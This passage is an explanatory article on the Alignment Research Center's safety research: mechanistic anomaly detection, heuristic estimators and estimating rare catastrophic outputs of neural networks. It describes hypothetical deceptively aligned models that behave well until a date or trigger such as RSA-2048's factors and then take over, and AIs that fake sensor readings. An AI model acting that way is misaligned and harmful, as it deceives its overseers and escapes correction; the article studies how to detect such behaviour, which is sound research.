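Daniel Filan interviewed Xu about mechanistic anomaly detection in 2023 on the podcast AXRP. Xu compared it to quality control in a factory, which can reject widgets with unusual measurements without knowing every way a widget can go wrong. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks the process that produces a model's output. It flags an input that the model handles in a new way, even if the input looks ordinary, and accepts strange inputs that the model handles as usual.

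This could also help with deceptive alignment. Filan described a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over the world. It checks the date every day, so one might say it reasons the same way on day 50 as on day 3. Xu supposed that training covers only the first 40 days. Any good explanation of why the model behaves well in training would have to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always returns true. On day 50 it returns false, so the explanation no longer holds, and developers can stop the model without knowing what it was about to do.

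The same rule can produce false alarms. For example, a model trained only on data from 2023 or earlier may have a harmless check on the year that gives a new result in 2024. Xu thought this manageable if new inputs come from the same range as the training inputs. If a model has handled a million examples safely, only about one in a million new inputs should trigger a mechanism that none of those examples used. People can inspect those cases and add the harmless ones to an approved list. This is harder when the world has changed and the AI has to respond.

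### An example with two sensors

The method needs a rule for deciding which reasons are normal. In the simplest version, the diamond can appear safe for *N* separate reasons, which occur in training with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>N</sub>*. The developers don't know which reasons involve tampering, but they have chosen the training examples carefully enough to believe that tampering accounts for less than a fraction ε of the total. They therefore consider every set of reasons *S* that could contain all the good ones:

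Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* over *k* in *S* ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p<sub>N</sub>*).

If any such set fails to explain a new prediction, they treat the prediction as suspect. With ε at 0.1%, they can drop reasons that together account for up to a thousandth of the training behaviour.

In Xu's example, a camera detects things that look like a diamond, and a scale detects things that weigh as much as one. The diamond is present in half the training cases, so each sensor is on half the time. Both are on in 50% of cases because they have a common cause, the diamond. If they were independent, both would be on in only ½ × ½ = 25% of cases, so an explanation that left out the diamond would miss half of the cases in which both sensors are on.

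Now suppose that when there is no diamond, each sensor comes on by mistake once in a thousand cases, independently of the other, so both come on by mistake once in a million. An explanation can leave out this coincidence and still account for about 99.9999% of the cases in which both sensors are on, which is enough for developers who require 99.9%. If a thief forces both sensors on, the shortened explanation covers a false reading from the camera or the scale alone, but not from both at once. Its failure on this input exposes the tampering.

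Xu acknowledged that this sounds absurd. If the camera is on and the scale is on, then logically both are on. The method works only if an explanation can account for each sensor without also accounting for the pair, and in 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation".

In the earlier puzzle about two cameras, the formulas alone couldn't distinguish a diamond from a hack. Here, developers also know how often things happened in training, where diamonds were common and tampering was rare, and they depend heavily on this. If tampering had caused even 1% of the training cases in which both sensors were on, developers could no longer leave tampering out, and the method would accept it as normal.

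### New problems and new solutions

Filan objected that good behaviour can also be new. Suppose the devil appears and says that the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. The AI has never had to think about chess, so its plan looks as anomalous as tampering. If developers described its reasoning broadly enough for chess to count as more of the same, then "wait until you can take over, and do it when you can" would also count as the same reasoning every day, including day 50.

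Xu called this objection "extremely valid". He replied that the test should apply to only part of the explanation. The sensors should show the diamond for the normal reason, that it is there, but it can be there for any reason, including a wall or a game of chess. To achieve this, he and ARC require that whatever developers leave out of the explanation, the rest must still account for each sensor separately on the new input. They then ask whether it must also account for both sensors together.

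Xu illustrated this with five levers, each of which costs $1 to pull. A robber is coming, which never happened in training. Pulling the first three levers builds a wall that stops him, the fourth forces one sensor on, and the fifth forces the other on. Protecting the diamond costs $3 and faking the readings costs $2, so an AI that looks for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will pull the last two levers.

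If the AI builds the wall instead, developers can explain the camera reading only by saying that the wall kept the diamond in place, and the same is true of the scale reading. They also can't drop the rule that a diamond turns on both sensors, because it accounts for nearly all the training data. Together these imply that both sensors are on, so the plan passes. If the AI pulls the last two levers, developers must include the effect of each lever on its own sensor, but they can drop the combination because it was very rare in training, so the plan fails.

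The reply is ingenious and does separate the wall from the fake readings, but it is less convincing when the AI itself is the common cause. Filan pointed out that if a capable AI's goal is to have both sensors on, that goal seems to explain both readings. Xu answered that the goal doesn't explain how a particular action works, and that a detailed account would still have to describe what the action did to each sensor. He found this confusing, and was also unsure how developers could know that the AI hadn't already been faking the readings in training. One idea was to begin with a randomly initialised system, which is too incoherent to hack anything, and check that later versions get their results for the same reasons.

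Filan also worried that a helpful AI might improve the sensors just by making people healthier or electronics more reliable. Xu suggested making these changes slowly. If the owners add a sixth camera, they can use the first five to confirm that all is well and then collect new training examples with all six. This seems workable for cameras, though it would give up some of the benefits of a fast-moving AI.

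ARC found other problems with the two-sensor solution. It needs two readings to compare, so it can't work with a single sensor. It also raises false alarms if normal behaviour has too many separate causes. If a diamond can stay in place for a billion equally common reasons and ε is one in a billion, developers can drop any one of those reasons, so a prediction that depends on just one of them looks as suspicious as tampering. And if developers could divide explanations however they liked, they could drop any individual case with almost no loss to the explanation, which would make the test meaningless. ARC put the two-sensor idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

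In the meantime, it suggested experiments. Backdoors are a convenient test because the experimenter knows that the trigger activates a different mechanism. Another test uses a Game of Life grid with two sensors 50 cells apart along each axis. In training, whenever the second sensor comes on exactly 200 steps after the first, the cause is a glider, a small moving pattern, travelling from one to the other. A detector should notice when two separate gliders happen to produce the same timing. Xu said that simpler techniques, such as retraining the model, already do well on these tests, but he doubted that those techniques would work in more complicated settings, so success on the tests can be misleading.

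Xu hoped that mechanistic anomaly detection would handle both deceptive alignment and ELK. He told Filan that the idea would most likely fail for one reason or another, in which case "we just get nothing". If it worked at all, he expected it to work in new situations as well as familiar ones. By June 2026, mechanistic anomaly detection was an optional part of ARC's plan.

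## Estimating what a network will do without proof or sampling

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs a precise notion of an explanation. ARC looked for one in the informal arguments that mathematicians use when they can't prove something. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call these heuristic arguments in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A heuristic argument supports an estimate without proving it, and further considerations can overturn it.

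### The presumption of independence

The paper takes its title from a rule for estimating the probability of *A* and *B* together. If you know how likely each one is but nothing about how they are related, you multiply the two probabilities. If someone later points out a relationship, you revise the answer.

Twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, show how this works. Near one million, a number is prime with probability about 1 in 13.82. If the primality of *x* tells us nothing about the primality of *x* + 2, the chance that both are prime is

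1/13.82 × 1/13.82 ≈ 1/191.

But the two are related. A prime of this size is odd, so *x* + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 works the other way. Since *x* is not a multiple of 3, *x* + 2 avoids being one only half the time, instead of the usual two-thirds, and this multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The corrections for 5 and 7 are 15/16 and 35/36. Taking every prime into account gives

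2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … ≈ 1.32,

which raises the estimate to about 1 in 145.

Sometimes a new consideration invalidates the estimate. The same rule gives a 1 in 191 chance of *x* and *x* + 1 both being prime, although one of them is always even. It also predicts that *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers, but it has none. The rule fails here because the equation's solutions are related. Every large solution comes from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for bad luck but not for the chance that everyone has overlooked something, which is a concern in a tool meant for safety.

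Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns an estimate of the quantity. Like a program that checks proofs, it evaluates arguments but doesn't have to invent them. They ask six things of it:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of *aX* + *bY* is *a* times its estimate of *X* plus *b* times its estimate of *Y*.
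- A proof that a quantity is at least zero can serve as an argument that keeps the estimate at or above zero.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
- Without a reason to think *X* and *Y* are related, its estimate of *XY* is the product of its estimates of *X* and *Y*.

The obvious candidates fail. One always returns the midpoint between the tightest lower and upper bounds that anyone has proved. Given two complicated quantities that are each 0 or 1, it may assign a probability of ½ to each of the four combinations, for a total of 2 instead of 1. The researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties.

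They deliberately don't require every argument to improve the estimate. Suppose three unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, and their true values are 1, −1 and −1. The initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first number is 1 moves the estimate to 1, further from the true sum of −1. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore mislead even an ideal estimator.

The paper's own candidate is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order ones are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher ones describe relationships among three or more quantities that pairs don't reveal. For two quantities,

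average of *XY* = (average of *X*) × (average of *Y*) + covariance of *X* and *Y*,

so presuming independence means setting the covariance to zero. Cumulant propagation goes through a calculation one step at a time, works out the cumulants of each result from those of its inputs, and drops the ones that nobody has given it a reason to track. This helps when parts of a calculation share inputs. In one small logic circuit from the paper, treating every gate as independent gives a 47% chance that the output is 1, but the true figure is 25%, because two of the gates depend on the same input.

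The 2022 version often returned "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. The researchers also lacked a satisfactory general rule for combining partial information, such as estimating the chance that three events all happen from what is known about each pair.

Logical induction, the subject of Xu's *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction*, also assigns probabilities to unproved statements, but by giving more weight to forecasting methods that have done well so far. It would give weight to the twin-prime argument only after similar arguments had made good predictions, whereas ARC wants an estimator that responds to the argument itself.

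### An estimator that can't predict its own errors

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton, Xu and colleagues proposed a further requirement. Suppose we want to estimate the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before we calculate any of them, a reasonable estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit from √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and once we know all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the exact answer.

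At the start, the estimator should expect no change in either direction. If it could tell that its estimate was going to fall, it should have lowered it already. Write G(*Y* | Π) for the estimate of *Y* given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The requirement is

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′).

When an estimator is given only some of the arguments, its estimate of what it would output given all of them should equal its current estimate. A related condition is that its error on one quantity shouldn't be predictable from its estimate of another.

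However, an estimator could satisfy the formula by cheating. It could detect when a question is about its own future estimate and repeat its present one. The formula is also a poor guide to building an estimator, because even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code.

The researchers therefore tried requiring that, over a stated collection of problems, the estimator's errors be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors of the answer. This condition doesn't refer to the estimator's estimates about itself, but it also ran into problems. For products of correlated bell-curve variables, they proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, so a fast method would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any logic puzzle. For the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries, their accurate estimator sometimes gave negative answers even when every entry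 was positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed. Two years after the first paper, ARC had a longer list of requirements but had not found an estimator that met them.

### Estimating very rare failures

In September 2024, Xu posted ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which describes joint work with seven colleagues and applies heuristic estimators to a more specific problem. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that might, very rarely, do something catastrophic. Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector, a program that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and want to know its average output over all the inputs the model might receive. The detector can be much too slow to check every action while the assistant is in use. ARC imagined, for instance, a weaker but trusted model that takes a very long time to evaluate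 each one.

Random testing can't measure risks this small, for the reasons given earlier. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them, works only if the search finds such inputs. A deceptively aligned model might behave badly only on an input that nobody can produce in advance. Xu and his colleagues therefore looked for methods that don't need an example of the failure.

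ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible gain with a version of the earlier example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of a catastrophe is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating this by sampling until a catastrophe occurs would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million. If the conditions in fact always occur together, the true risk is a trillion times the estimate, so the estimate's accuracy depends almost entirely on getting the relationships between the conditions right.

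In a real network, the relationships are among activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. One approach is to describe the activations in a layer by a bell curve with the right averages and covariances, calculate how the next layer changes that curve, fit a new curve to the result, and continue to the output. The tail of the final curve gives a probability even for outputs that never appeared in a sample. But a curve can fit most of a distribution well and still be badly wrong in the tail.

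Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton ran the first experiment, described in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. They used small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token, or word fragment, as the most likely next one across a specified distribution of prompts. This is far simpler than detecting catastrophes, but it has a definite right answer.

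They compared two families of methods. Importance sampling draws prompts that favour the target token more often than they would normally occur, then gives them less weight to compensate. If it draws a prompt a thousand times as often as normal, each success on that prompt counts for a thousandth. Activation extrapolation collects ordinary samples and extends the pattern of activations beyond them. *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* describes a version in which the researchers take the scores that the model gives to every token for each sample, and split them into a part along one important direction and a remainder. They then pair every first part with every remainder, so a thousand samples give a million pairs. The estimate is the fraction of pairs in which the target token has the highest score. This applies the presumption of independence to the two parts.

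Importance sampling performed best. Hilton explained in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, that activation extrapolation still beat ordinary sampling. The result was disappointing for ARC because the method closest to its theory did worse than importance sampling. But importance sampling has to find prompts that produce the rare output, so it would fail if no search could find the trigger. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which approach would work better against a deceptive model.

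### The matching sampling principle

Xu is not an author of ARC's main results from 2025 and 2026. Eric Neyman, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu, Michael Winer, Hilton and George Robinson gave the programme a new target, the matching sampling principle, which is the conjecture that a method can use a model's structure to estimate its behaviour at least as well as random sampling.

More precisely, suppose there is enough time to run a network on *N* random inputs. Averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of Var/*N*, where Var is the variance of the output. The principle says that for every type of network there is an estimator which, given a suitable explanation of the particular network's structure, takes no more than about the same time and satisfies

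average squared error ≤ Var/*N*.

The explanation can be at most roughly as long as the list of the network's weights. The researchers also require the estimator to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't just be the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC hasn't managed to define formally. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, offers the rule of thumb that an estimator should never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. Suppose there is an argument that a network's average output is 0, and then a hundred test inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred inputs as 1 and leave the millions of others at 0 until it had an explanation that covered them. This is less perverse than it looks, because the bank in the earlier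 example has the same reason to be cautious about a million correct payments.

To show how an estimator could match sampling by using an explanation, ARC considers a circuit that seems likely to output 1 half the time but actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If shared inputs cause the difference, the explanation can point them out. If instead only ten input bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation can identify those bits, and the estimator can check every combination. ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. It also conjectures that a second program could build the explanation while the network trains, using a similar amount of compute, which would roughly double the total.

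### Success with random networks

The best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a basic neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The researchers estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights, like those of a network before training, without running the MLPs on any inputs.

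Their method is a refined form of cumulant propagation. In a wide network, the covariance between two different neurons is small, but a neuron's own variance is not, so the method separately handles terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When the researchers removed this refinement and one other, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

For a network with *n* neurons in each layer and a target squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to *n*/ε². The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials, and requires ε to be small enough. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version fell behind.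 These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the method often takes longer to run because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

The most encouraging result was for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. For probabilities that small, sampling with the same computation does worse than guessing zero. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

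A random network has learned nothing, so it has no goals to hide. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains why training makes estimation harder. In a random network the activations stay close to a bell curve, so the method can ignore most complicated relationships among neurons. Training can make a few of those relationships very important. ARC imagines giving the estimator "advice" about which ones to track and updating that advice with every training step. It compares estimating random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and updating the advice to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder. In 2025 it reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer of weights is trained.

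Winer adds that even with a solution for trained networks, ARC would still need a way to describe real-world inputs and a mathematical definition of the behaviour it wants. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for improving the random-network methods.

### Matolcsi's doubts and Christiano's bet

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) gives the ambitious version about a 0% chance of working and says ARC researchers usually gave it 10–20%. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

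Matolcsi's greatest worry was about what he called empirical regularities. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the words appeared together in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation of the model has to accept some facts like this without explaining them. But if it may also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" in this way, it can't be used to detect deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may leave unexplained.

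He also asks how a program would determine what is worth explaining. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A program that looks for the best explanation might use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive.

An early reply from ARC conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem of empirical regularities. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder answer in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to accept unexplained facts only about the data. For example, ARC should be able to work out, without playing any games, how much losing its queen hurts a chess program's chances. ARC would prefer the facts about the data to be simple. "Obama follows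 Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. The explanation would describe the model's learned structure, and the estimator would handle unimportant details by spending more time on a question. This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, but it commits ARC to explaining more, and ARC hasn't yet shown that it can explain an ordinary trained network.

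Matolcsi has separate doubts about estimating rare events. Suppose a model turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. How often such prompts occur depends on how people write, which the model's weights may not reveal. ARC replies that the estimator needs only as much information as the model has, but after a year at ARC Matolcsi still couldn't say what that meant.

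He also repeats an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The factors are easy to check but extremely hard to find, so they will almost certainly have a negligible probability under any distribution of test inputs that developers construct beforehand. Even a perfect estimate of the risk on those inputs would be so tiny that training against it would probably not change the model's plan. ARC accepts that basic low-probability estimation can't handle this case and expects to need a more sophisticated version or mechanistic anomaly detection.

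Christiano, who had left ARC by April 2024, returned as executive director in August 2026. He describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

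Both men therefore expect the full plan to fail. Matolcsi agrees that a 10–20% chance of success would clearly justify the work, so they disagree mainly about whether the odds are that high. Christiano thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the bet is bad, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
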